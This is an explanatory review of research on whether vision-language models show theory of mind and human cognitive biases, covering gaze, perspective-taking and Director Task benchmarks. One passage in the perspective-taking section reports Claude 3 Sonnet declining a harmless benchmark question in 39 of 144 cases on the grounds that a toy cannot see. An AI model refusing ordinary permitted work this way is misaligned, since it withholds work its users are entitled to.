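# Whether vision-language models have theory of mind and model human cognitive biases

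## What would it mean for a model to understand a mind or a human bias?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Because much of what cameras record is people, users increasingly ask these models what someone in a picture can see, what she believes, or what she will do next. Answering well seems to require theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and perceptions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. It is harder to anticipate a cognitive bias, a systematic and predictable error in human perception or judgement. Both tasks test whether a model can give the answer a particular person would give when that answer differs from the model's own.

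### From picture to answer

Most VLMs connect three parts in sequence. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an openly published model, uses this design, and the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats it as standard.

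The language model that produces the answer has learned from text which answers tend to follow which questions. When asked the colour of a banana in a photograph, it can answer "yellow" without using the photograph. An answer can therefore come from the picture, text statistics or a mixture of the two, and its wording won't show which. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows that a model that ignores the image can reach nearly as low a training loss (the error score that training reduces) as one that uses it, and that more data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two models.

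### Theory of mind and the Sally–Anne test

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in a 1978 paper about chimpanzees. The best-known test came in 1985, when Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted out a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, which 23 of the 27 typically developing children in the study gave. Children under four mostly say the box.

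The test depends on Sally's belief being false. If Anne had left the marble in the basket, a child could correctly answer "the basket" by considering only where the marble is, without considering what Sally believes. Because Anne moves the marble to the box, a child who reports her own knowledge says "box" and gets it wrong. This is an egocentric error, an answer from one's own viewpoint when the question requires another person's.

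Including a false belief isn't enough to make a test valid, however. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) adopts two criteria that Quesque and Rossetti formulated in 2020: the task must require distinguishing another's mental state from one's own knowledge, and the tester must be able to rule out simpler processes such as keyword matching. The Sally–Anne test meets the first criterion but is weak on the second, since the rule "name the place mentioned first" also yields "basket". Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give the example of a fork that Anne leaves in the kitchen and Sally moves to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually in kitchens.

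The usual remedy is a matched true-belief story in which the character watches the move, so the crude rule gives the wrong answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, built such pairs into GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with accompanying text. Two agents move around a three-room map, and a closed door blocks an agent's view of what happens behind it.

Belief is one part of theory of mind among several, and the Sally–Anne scene has room for the others that researchers usually test:

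- Perception: could Sally see Anne move the marble?
- Belief: where does Sally think it is?
- Goal: what is she trying to get when she walks to the basket?
- Intention: did Anne mean to trick her, or was she tidying up?
- Emotion: how will Sally feel when she finds the basket empty?

Success on one of these is poor evidence of success on the others. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 46 kinds of written task, either adapted from psychology or newly devised. Most scores on emotion, desire and non-literal speech fell between 80% and 95%, but the median score on perception was about 20%.

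### Sharing, predicting and imitating a bias

People judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object. This usually works, because distant things tend to look less sharp, but it leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used this perceptual bias to introduce their account of similar errors in judgement. In one of their problems, 95 students compared a larger hospital, with about 45 births a day, and a smaller one, with about 15, and judged which would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, with roughly 55 expected days against 25, because the proportion of boys varies more when there are fewer births. Of the students, 53 answered "about the same", and the other 42 split evenly between the two hospitals.

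A model can share, predict or imitate this error, and discussions of "human-like bias" in AI often fail to distinguish the three. A model shares the bias if it answers "about the same" when given the problem directly. It predicts the bias if it answers "about the same" when asked what most students will say. It imitates the bias if it gives that answer when told to play a student who has never studied statistics. The answer is the same in each case, but any one of these can occur without the others, as these hypothetical models show.

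| | Asked the problem itself | Asked what most students will answer | Told to answer as a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | About the same | The larger | The larger |
| Predicts only | The smaller | About the same | The smaller |
| Imitates only | The smaller | The smaller | About the same |

Each of the rows is plausible. A model that treats "about the same" as correct might forecast that untrained students will choose the bigger number. A model that forecasts well might still reveal that it knows the correct answer when it plays a role. A model can also play a confused student convincingly while forecasting that real students will reason well.

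If a model answers "about the same" both to the hospital problem and to the question about students, its forecast is right, but it may only be giving its own answer twice. As in the Sally–Anne test, the result is more informative when the model knows the correct answer and still forecasts the mistake. Capable models should often be in that position, since Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that advanced large models frequently respond rationally in tasks that depend on beliefs. The hospital problem is also famous, so a serious test would need new numbers and a new setting to rule out recall from a textbook.

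Sharing a bias and predicting it in people need separate measurements. To measure sharing, *CogBias* (2026) gives a model two versions of each item, a control and one designed to trigger the bias, and records how far the answer shifts. This doesn't measure prediction, and Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, observe that most earlier work measured only sharing. They also warn that accuracy on individuals can mislead. A model that predicted "about the same" for every one of the 95 students would be right 53 times but would miss that over a fifth of them solved the problem.

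*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of choices between gambles to test separately how well models predict people's choices and how well they imitate them. When GPT-4o, now an old model, reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. When it chose as if it were a participant, the correlation was 0.90. For real participants it was 0.48, so the model was too rational to match people in either task.

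### Two readings of "has theory of mind"

Researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by it. On a behavioural reading, a model has theory of mind if it reliably predicts what people will think and do, even when conditions change. A representational reading also requires the predictions to depend on an internal state that represents the other person's mental state. Hu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between matching people's behaviour and matching their computations, which they illustrate with multiplication. A large enough lookup table gives the right products without multiplying. Adding an entry each time the table fails improves its score without changing its method.

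Evidence for the behavioural reading comes from changing the surface of a problem while keeping its logic. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) does this with two sets of stories. In one, a man chooses between a box beside him and a basket fifty steps away, given what he believes about the fruit in each and which fruit he likes. In the other, he chooses between a film starting in five minutes and one starting in ninety, given his beliefs about their genres. Each case in one set has a logically equivalent case in the other. GPT-4o (tested in November 2024) agreed best with a human-like model of choice in both sets, but its predictions for matching cases correlated at only 0.48. If it applied a single rule to both sets, the correlation should be close to 1.

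This counts against GPT-4o, though perhaps less than the title suggests. People might also treat fifty steps and an eighty-five-minute wait differently, and the study deliberately set no human benchmark. Failures on altered stories need the same care. Hu and colleagues discuss a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When researchers made the bag transparent, earlier models still predicted that Sam would believe the label. A later experiment found that people also do worse on such altered stories, so these errors don't prove that the models relied on a shallow trick. A model may misunderstand what transparency implies for the scene rather than what Sam would believe given that scene.

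Right answers alone can't establish the representational reading, so researchers look inside the model for information about beliefs. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of a VLM's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the model's input. From the middle layers onward, many heads carried enough information to separate correct from incorrect statements of a character's belief. Pushing the activity of those heads in the relevant direction also improved the model's answers, which is stronger evidence because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

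We must also show that the state is about a mind. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied two text-only models by copying the output of single attention heads from one story into a matched one. They found a group of heads in the middle layers that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the facts, and a later group that retrieves the answer. But the middle heads respond in much the same way to stories about a photograph taken before its subject moved, and to computer code in which a variable keeps an old value. In their main model, a signal extracted from photograph stories shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits (the raw scores from which a model picks its next word), compared with 20.9 for the signal from belief stories.

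In people, by contrast, a region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have a mechanism specific to beliefs. Their finding satisfies part of the representational reading, since the model detects that a record and the world disagree, and this drives its answer. But this is a limited kind of mental state. A mechanism for spotting outdated records is enough to predict where Sally will look for her marble, but there is no reason to expect it to help infer what Sally wants or why Anne moved the marble.

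Evidence about a model's inner workings matters even to someone who only wants a usable forecast. The behavioural reading may not be sufficient for that purpose, because nobody can test every condition, and evidence about the inner workings bears on how the model will do in situations that no test included.

### What a score is worth

Imagine a test of 100 questions about silent video clips. In each clip someone puts an object away and leaves, and another person moves it. A typical question is "Where will the woman look for her keys?", and the options are drawer, handbag, coat pocket and shelf. A model gets 70 right.

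The chance level is the score expected from blind guessing, here 25. A model can beat this without grasping the woman's belief. If only the drawer and the handbag appear in the clip, a model that recognises them and guesses between them gets about 50. Models can also favour an option because of its position. Those in *CogBias* chose the first option 77–79% of the time in its test of this tendency, which would inflate the score if correct answers tended to come first. Tong and colleagues therefore asked each question five times with the options in different orders. With four options, the 20% on perception is below chance, so something was drawing the models towards particular wrong answers, as egocentric errors would.

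The human baseline is what people score on the same questions under the same conditions. If people score 92 on the keys test, a model that scores 70 is 22 points below the human baseline, not the 30 points that separate it from a perfect score. Li and colleagues measured their baseline with twelve adults, who each answered 100 of the 500 test questions. Questions about bias require measuring both how people answer and how well they predict each other's answers. Those predictions can be poor. According to Liu and colleagues, people also expect others to be more rational than they really are, so a model can agree closely with human expectations and still be wrong about human behaviour.

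The blind baseline is the score a model gets when the tester withholds the image or video. Suppose a model scores 70 on the keys test with the clips and 60 without them, because a drawer is a likely place for keys. The clips added only 10 points, so the 70 looks much less impressive. Models often keep most of their score without the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six general and medical benchmarks in *MIRAGE*, and four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average.

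The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model scores without the image. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told that the image was missing and that it should guess than when given the ordinary question with no image attached. A blind baseline that relies on an instruction to guess can therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone. Each test also needs its own blind baseline, because the accuracy gained from the image ranged from about 1 to 77 percentage points across the ten subject areas in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*.

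## Can the models work out what another person sees?

To predict where Sally will look for her marble, an observer first has to work out what she could see. A written story can include this information, but a VLM has to get it from the picture. It must work out which way a person is looking, whether anything blocks their view, and sometimes how an object looks from the other side.

### Which object is she looking at?

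*Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 900 photographs of a person at a table, looking at one of the objects on it. The model had to pick that object from a list. To vary the difficulty, the researchers put two, three or four objects on the table, changed the distance between them, and photographed the scene from the front and from each side. Guessing would be right about 42% of the time on average.

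The 65 people in the study got 91% right. Of the 111 VLMs, 94 did not score significantly better than guessing. With 900 photographs, a score of about 45% would have been significantly better, so these models got almost nothing about gaze from the images. When people erred, they usually chose the object next to the right one, while the models spread their answers almost evenly. Larger and newer models did no better than smaller and older ones.

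Zhang and colleagues then examined five of the best models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got about half the answers right. Relative to guessing, all five did worse when there were more objects, and four did worse when the objects were closer together, so they were using some information from the picture. People found the side views harder, presumably because less of the eyes is visible, but the models showed no clear effect of viewing angle. The researchers suspected that the models were following the head and ignoring the eyes, although the sample was too small to rule out an effect of viewing angle for some models.

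### Eyes or head?

Much the same team tested this suspicion directly in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). A man posed for 1,360 new photographs. For some of them, he kept his head pointed at one object and moved only his eyes from object to object, so any two of these photographs differ only in the eyes. A model should change its answer between the two if it uses the direction of the eyes, and give the same answer if it uses the direction of the head.

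When a man's head and eyes pointed at different objects and there were at least three objects to choose from, the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 picked the one his head faced more often than the one he was looking at. Its answers did not reliably shift as his eyes moved farther from where his head pointed. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model from late 2025, behaved the same way. The older GPT-4o did use the eyes a little, since its answers shifted in the direction the eyes had moved.

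The scores below come from photographs in which the man turned his head however he liked. The human scores come from the 2025 photographs, which the researchers consider about equally hard.

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Several simpler explanations do not account for the models' errors. Listing the objects from left to right in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by only about 2 points, so it was not mixing up the kettle and the tulips. Instructions to find the eyes and trace the line of sight significantly changed only one model's accuracy, by less than a point. Sharper images did not help GPT-5.2 either. Following the head cannot be the whole problem, because the models also did worse than people when the head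 and eyes pointed at the same object. They must have been misjudging the head's direction as well.

The researchers attribute this to the training data, because photographs on the internet seldom show the eyes in detail and the head usually points where the eyes do. To test this explanation, they trained GazeLLE, a vision model built to estimate gaze, further on their own photographs. Its accuracy when head and eyes disagreed rose from 16% to 34%. This shows that suitable examples can reduce the reliance on head direction in one specialised model, which is not a VLM. The test photographs also showed the same people and objects as the training ones, so the gain might be smaller with new faces.

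### Does reasoning help, and have newer models caught up?

The prompts in the 2026 study asked for a letter and no reasoning, and GPT-5.2 complied, which may have hurt its performance. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) asked models to mark the point in a picture where a person is looking. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, the gaze direction implied by its answer was off by 48.5° on average. When the prompt included two worked examples with their reasoning, the error fell to 30.7°.

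In results published in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 16.4° and GPT-5.4 by 22.4° with the same kind of prompt. The best specialised gaze model and a human were each off by 11.0° on the same collection of photographs. The VLMs came closer to the specialised models when judging whether two people were looking at each other. GPT-5.4 scored 0.88 and the best specialised model 0.90, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. A baseline without access to the images scored near chance, so the answers about pairs of people did depend on the image.

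These results do not show that reasoning makes a model read the eyes, because following the direction of the head is often enough in ordinary photographs. GazeLLE, for example, performs as well as people on GazeFollow, the collection that supplied the pictures for the measurements in degrees, but it got only 47% right on the 2026 photographs with four objects.

*LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published in November, has the most recent scores, covering 33 VLMs. One of its tasks asks in which of four directions a person is looking. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 78.5% right, compared with 38.5% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Google's models, at least, have improved a great deal on this kind of question. GPT-5.6 Sol got 57.3%. In another task, the description of a person fits several people in the picture, so the model should decline to answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash declined 62% of the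 time and GPT-5.6 Sol 5%. If a picture shows several men in jackets, a user who asks GPT-5.6 Sol what "the man in the jacket" is looking at may get an answer about the wrong man.

Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 303,000 questions about gaze. It scored 86.3% on the four directions, while the original Qwen model scored 23.7%, about what guessing would give. The test questions come from the same collections as the training questions, which favours their model over the other 33. But their model also beat specialised gaze models on two collections it had not trained on. This fits the view that VLMs are limited more by a lack of suitable training examples than by their size.

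### Two levels of perspective-taking

Knowing which way someone is looking is not enough to work out what she sees. Suppose Tom and Priya sit on opposite sides of a table. Tom has a mug beside him, but a cereal box hides it from Priya. A card lies between them and reads "6" from Tom's side.

Level-1 perspective-taking is judging what another person can see, such as whether Priya can see the mug. Tom can work this out by imagining a straight line from her eyes to the mug and noticing that the box is in the way.

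Tom sees a 6 on a card, and Priya, facing him across the card, sees a 9. Tom can't work out which number she sees from her line of sight alone, since they can both see the card. He needs level-2 perspective-taking, which means judging how something looks from where another person stands. People often do this by rotating the image in their minds, which takes longer the larger the angle.

Children can usually make level-1 judgements by the age of two. Level-2 judgements come later, at an age that depends on the task. In Jean Piaget's classic test, a child looks at a model of three mountains and picks the photograph that shows what someone on another side sees. Four-year-olds typically make the egocentric error of picking their own view, and children answer reliably at seven or eight.

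### FlipSet: what does the monkey see?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, turned the 6-and-9 idea into a level-2 test called FlipSet. Each photograph shows a printed card with a toy monkey on the far side, and the question is what the monkey sees on the card. If the card reads "81" to the camera, the options are:

- 18, the answer the test counts as correct
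- 81, the camera's own view
- 78, which looks similar to the correct answer
- 87, an unrelated number

There are 28 strings of letters and digits, and each appears with its options in 12 different orders. The researchers tested 103 openly available models from families such as Qwen, Llama and LLaVA, with no GPT, Gemini or Claude models among them. Guessing would give 25%, but the average was 9.0%, the best model reached 33.9%, and 91% of the models scored below chance. The models gave the camera's view in 75.9% of all answers, which is about 83% of their errors. (The paper's abstract gives the 75.9% as a share of errors.)

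To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave 24 of the models two control tasks with the same pictures. In one, the model only had to judge visibility, which tested whether it could tell that the monkey's view differs from the camera's. In the other, it had to rotate the string without having to consider a monkey. The models averaged 90.4% on the visibility task, 26.1% on rotation and 10.3% on the full problem.

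The researchers conclude that the models have two abilities that they fail to combine. If the full problem needs both abilities, and success on one does not affect success on the other, a model's expected score is roughly the product of its scores on the two control tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100% on visibility and 50.5% on rotation, so its expected score on the full problem was about 50.5%, but it scored 33.9%. Of the 24 models, 22 fell below their expected scores.

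This argument is convincing only for models like Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On average, the models did barely better than guessing on rotation alone, so most had little rotation ability to combine with anything. The scores do suggest, however, that what the models got right in the visibility task did not influence their answers in the full one. A model that recognises that the monkey's view is different, but cannot rotate, could rule out "81" and guess among the other three options. It would then score about 33%, whereas the models averaged 10.3%.

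The photographs are flawed, however, because the card stands upright with the monkey behind it. The string would look upside down to the monkey if the card lay flat between the monkey and the camera, like the card between Tom and Priya. From behind an upright card, the monkey would see blank paper, or a mirror image if the print showed through. The difference hardly matters for "81", because both changes give something like "18", but it does matter for letters. A "q" becomes "b" when turned upside down and "p" when mirrored. DeepSeek-VL-7B answered "p" to that item, and the test marked it wrong.

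A model that takes the scene literally may find no correct option and choose what is written on the card. DeepSeek-VL2 explained one egocentric answer by noting that the monkey faces the back of the card but the number stays the same. Some of FlipSet's egocentric errors may therefore come from how the models understood the question. Human scores on the same photographs would show how natural the literal reading is.

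### Can a model understand intentions without taking perspectives?

PerspectBench, another level-2 test, avoids the upright card. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the mountains in Piaget's task with a few cans and placed a doll to look at them from different angles. None of 37 models, including GPT-4o, beat the chance level of about 29%. The scores were again significantly below chance, as they would be if the models were reporting their own view rather than the doll's.

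The same 37 models did much better on IntentBench, a set of 100 questions about what people in everyday scenes are trying to do. All of them scored above chance (25%), and the best came close to human scores. Larger models did better on intentions but not on perspectives, and scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.03). Gao and colleagues infer that understanding intentions may not require perspective-taking. General knowledge of how people behave might be enough.

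But the intention questions may simply have been easier to guess. If a photograph shows a man kneeling beside a car with a jack and a spare wheel, a model asked what he intends to do can choose "change the tyre" because that is what people with jacks and spare wheels usually do. It might choose correctly without the photograph if the question mentions the car. Common associations like this don't help a model work out how three cans look from the left. Gao and colleagues report no blind baseline, so we can't tell how many of the intention questions can be answered from the text alone.

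They acknowledge that IntentBench uses everyday scenes while PerspectBench uses laboratory arrangements, which may be rarer in training data, but reply that models confused by unfamiliar pictures would score near chance, not below it. This is a good defence of the perspective result, but it doesn't show that the intention questions required any understanding of a mind. The lack of correlation is also weak evidence. When every model fails one of the tests, differences in their scores on it may reflect how strongly each model defaults to its own view rather than how well it can work out another person's.

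Asking several questions about the same picture is one way to deal with the mismatch between scenes. *Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?* (2025) did this with over 2,200 questions and 61 models. The abilities' order of difficulty was roughly the same for the models as for people, except for level-2 perspective-taking. The gap therefore remains when the pictures are the same, although one question about a picture can still be easier to guess than another.

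The inference also depends on which intentions a test includes. For example, whether a man meant to step on a child's toy depends partly on whether he could see it, so a model that cannot work out what he saw has to guess. The evidence shows that models can answer many questions about intention without level-2 perspective-taking, but it doesn't show that they could answer this one, which requires a level-1 judgement about whether the man could see the toy.

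### Changing one thing at a time

Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, also asked several questions about each picture but controlled the pictures much more tightly. Their test, Isle-Brick-V2, has 144 photographs, each showing a LEGO figure and one object. They used nine pairs of figure and object, put the object in four positions, turned the figure towards or away from it, and photographed each arrangement from above and from table height.

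This is a minimal-contrast design, in which two scenes differ in a single relevant respect. Turning the figure round changes the correct answer to "does it see the object?" from yes to no, while the object, the lighting and the camera stay the same. A model that answers yes whenever a figure and an object are close together will get one scene right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%.

Each photograph comes with seven questions, which the models answered in their own words. Three test basic recognition, such as counting the figures, and most models got nearly all of them right. The other four questions are below, with scores for four of the nine models. "Direction" means north, south, east or west, with north at the top of the picture.

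| | Direction of the object from the figure | Direction the figure faces | Does it see the object? (level 1) | Where is the object from its viewpoint? (level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 98.6% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 89.9% | 55.6% | 56.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (2025) | 95.8% | 64.6% | 59.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (November 2025) | 87.5% | 47.2% | 54.2% | 36.8% |

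The models usually located the object correctly but often misjudged which way the figure was facing. Some strongly favoured one direction, which for GPT-4-Turbo was "east". It still favoured "east" when the researchers enlarged the figure or printed the compass directions on the image. When they replaced the figure with a real person, it answered "east" for all eight photographs.

Góral and colleagues tested whether the models scored poorly at level 1 because they misread the figure's direction. They put the correct direction in the prompt, so a model only had to compare it with the direction of the object, which most models could already identify. Scores barely improved. This is better evidence than FlipSet provides that the models fail to combine information, because here they demonstrably had one piece and the prompt supplied the other.

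Some failures had nothing to do with perspective. Claude 3 Sonnet rejected the level-1 question in 39 of the 144 cases, often by pointing out that a toy cannot see.

A model that always answered "front" would score 50% on the level-2 task, which is more than eight of the nine models achieved. This is because the object is in front of the figure in half of the scenes and behind it in the other half, and "front" earns full credit even when the full answer is "front, left". The task also doesn't require mental rotation, because the object is in front of the figure if the figure can see it and behind the figure if not. If GPT-4o had turned its level-1 answers into "front" and "back", it would have scored about 87.5% instead of 59.0%.

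In the Director Task, a model has to act on what another person can see. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on it in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models made egocentric errors in 78% of trials, but reasoning corrected the problem in several of them. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) reports a similar benefit from first asking the model about the other person's view. The nine models in the first study date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers capped each answer at 128 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a problem, so a newer model might do better with more room.

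The FlipSet paper concludes the opposite, that reasoning often makes egocentric answers more likely. But it illustrates this with explanations from three older open models, which are weak evidence about models trained to reason at length. The very low level-2 scores from 2024 and 2025 reliably show how the models tested then did when answering briefly, but they are a poor guide to how a late-2026 model will do when it can reason at length.

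## Do the models use another person's viewpoint when they act?

Psychologists use the Director Task to test whether people who can work out what another person sees also use that knowledge when they act. Suppose a small, a medium and a large block stand on a table between a model and a person called the director. A partition hides the large block from the director but not from the model. The director says, "Move the largest block." The largest block she can see is the medium one, so the model should move that. If it moves the large block, it makes an egocentric error.

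The task requires only level-1 perspective-taking, because it doesn't matter how the blocks look to the director. It is difficult because the model has to take her view into account without a reminder in the request.

### People make this error too

In Boaz Keysar and colleagues' 2000 experiment, the objects stood in a grid of slots, some of which had backs that blocked the director's view. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an episode in which the director asked for the tape, meaning a cassette that both people could see. The participant looked first at a roll of sticky tape in a blocked slot, then reached for it. Many other participants also reached for the object the director couldn't see, although they could see which slots had backs.

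In a 2004 experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite in their Director Task study of VLMs, children with an average age of six made egocentric reaches 52% of the time, compared with 24% for adults.

The adults have theory of mind but don't always use it. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* notes that adults easily pass tests of understanding other minds, but vary a lot in how far they use that understanding in conversation. It gives the example of Prue Leith, a judge on *The Great British Bake Off*, who congratulated the 2017 winner on Twitter hours before the final aired because she had forgotten that she was in a time zone ahead of Britain's.

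The wording of the request also matters. *Perspective-taking across cultures* found British and Taiwanese adults equally egocentric when the director's words fitted a hidden object best. Earlier experiments had found no egocentric errors in people's responses, probably because their requests were ambiguous. If a request fits two objects equally well, the listener notices the ambiguity and looks for a way to resolve it, such as considering what the director can see. A request for "the largest block" is harder because it describes the hidden block perfectly, so the listener has no hint of a misunderstanding.

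Psychologists disagree about what happens in the listener's mind. According to *Adolescents are delayed at inferring complex social intentions in others*, evidence from adults counts strongly against the idea that listeners always start from their own view and then correct it. Interpretation seems to depend on how well the words fit each object and on the listener's ability to ignore a tempting but irrelevant object.

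Some experiments remove the director to test whether her viewpoint makes the task hard. *Personality traits and theory of mind* describes a version with eight objects on a four-by-four set of shelves, where the director stands behind the shelves in one condition and is absent in the other. With no director, participants can follow a rule that excludes the same objects. Adults have made more errors with a director than with such a rule, but *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules* reports fewer errors with a director. Whichever pattern holds, a person or a model can exclude the right objects without considering anyone's viewpoint.

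### Right about the view, wrong about the move

In a study published in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues showed nine leading models 12 scenes like the one with the three blocks. In one prompt, they asked which blocks the director could see. In another, they gave her request and asked which block to move. In a third, they asked both questions, starting with the one about her view. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how many of the 12 scenes each model got right.

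| | What she sees, asked alone | Which block to move, asked alone | What she sees, asked together | Which block to move, asked together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
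| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 71.3% | 12.0% | 63.9% | 59.3% |

The models usually identified correctly what the director could see, but when they had to move a block, they chose the one hidden from the director 77.8% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no errors. The other eight models together made one correct move out of 96.

Asking the models about the director's view before they moved a block raised the share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%, but it did not help every model. GPT-5.4 still got every move wrong. When it had to answer both questions, it also misreported her view in nine of the 12 scenes, so it seldom had a correct view to act on. Claude Opus 4.7 more clearly failed to use correct information. It reported her view correctly in eight scenes but made only two correct moves, so it moved the wrong block in at least six of those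 eight scenes.

To check that the models could tell the blocks apart and follow the instruction, the researchers removed the partition in one control and moved the director to the model's side of the table in another. In both, the correct block was the largest or smallest in the model's own view. All seven models that took these controls got at least 11 of 12 right, so the errors in the main task came from the difference in viewpoint. However, when the director was on the model's side, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly listed the blocks she could see in only seven scenes. It may have treated whatever was behind the partition as hidden from her, regardless of where she stood. Adding a fourth block to the main task hardly changed the results.

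Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models err like children rather than adults. They base this on the gap between a group's accuracy in judging the director's view and its accuracy in choosing a block. The gap was 59 percentage points for the models, about 44 for adults, 72 for children aged seven to nine, and 59 for those aged 14 to 17. But a group can have a small gap because it does badly on both questions. Kimi K2.6 had a gap of 42 points, the closest of the nine models to the adult figure, and it never moved the right block. Error rates are more informative, and the models' 78% is well above the 52% for six-year-olds in the 2004 experiment, although that experiment counted reaches for objects and may not have been equally hard.

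### Asking about the view can also cause errors

Many tests of this kind ask a model what someone sees or knows and then, in the same prompt, what to do. If the model answers the first question correctly but chooses the wrong action, researchers say that it failed to use what it knew. Guo, Ren and colleagues tested whether asking the first question itself affects the action in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (October 2026).

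The test used 160 computer-drawn scenes in which a partition hides the largest of three or four numbered blocks from the director. The prompt explained when she could see a block, quoted her saying "move the largest block", and asked, "Which number will you move?" It had two versions, identical except that one first asked which blocks she could see. Each model saw each scene five times per version, giving 800 replies per version, and could reason before answering.

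The table shows how often the models chose the hidden block. The last column comes from a version with an added sentence telling the model that the director doesn't know about the blocks she can't see and refers only to those she can.

| | Without the question about her view | With the question | With the question and the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
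| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | not tested |

The question raised the share of hidden-block choices by 12 to 88 percentage points on the six GPT models and by 17 points on Qwen3.8-27B. It had no detectable effect on the other two. Muse Glimmer-30B made a different mistake. When it chose the hidden block, it had nearly always listed that block as visible to the director. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, was tested only with the question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies, so the question does not mislead every model.

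Guo and colleagues think that asking a model about the director's view changes how it interprets the request that follows, and they compare this to an effect in surveys. When an interviewer introduces two questions together, one about people's relationship and one about their life as a whole, people leave the relationship out of their second answer because they have already covered it. Similarly, a model that has just described the director's view may take "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view.

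Further comparisons support this. When the second question was "Which number does the director mean?", starting with the question about her view raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points. Asking how many blocks were on the table, instead of asking about her view, changed the choices by at most 5.4 points in the five GPT models given that question. Telling the models which blocks she could see did far less harm than asking them. Qwen3.8-27B also returns its reasoning, in which it interpreted "the largest block" as the largest in its own view 39% of the time with the question about the director's view and 12% without it. In 318 of the 334 cases where it chose a hidden block after that question, it had reasoned that the director couldn't see the block.

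### Is choosing the hidden block always a mistake?

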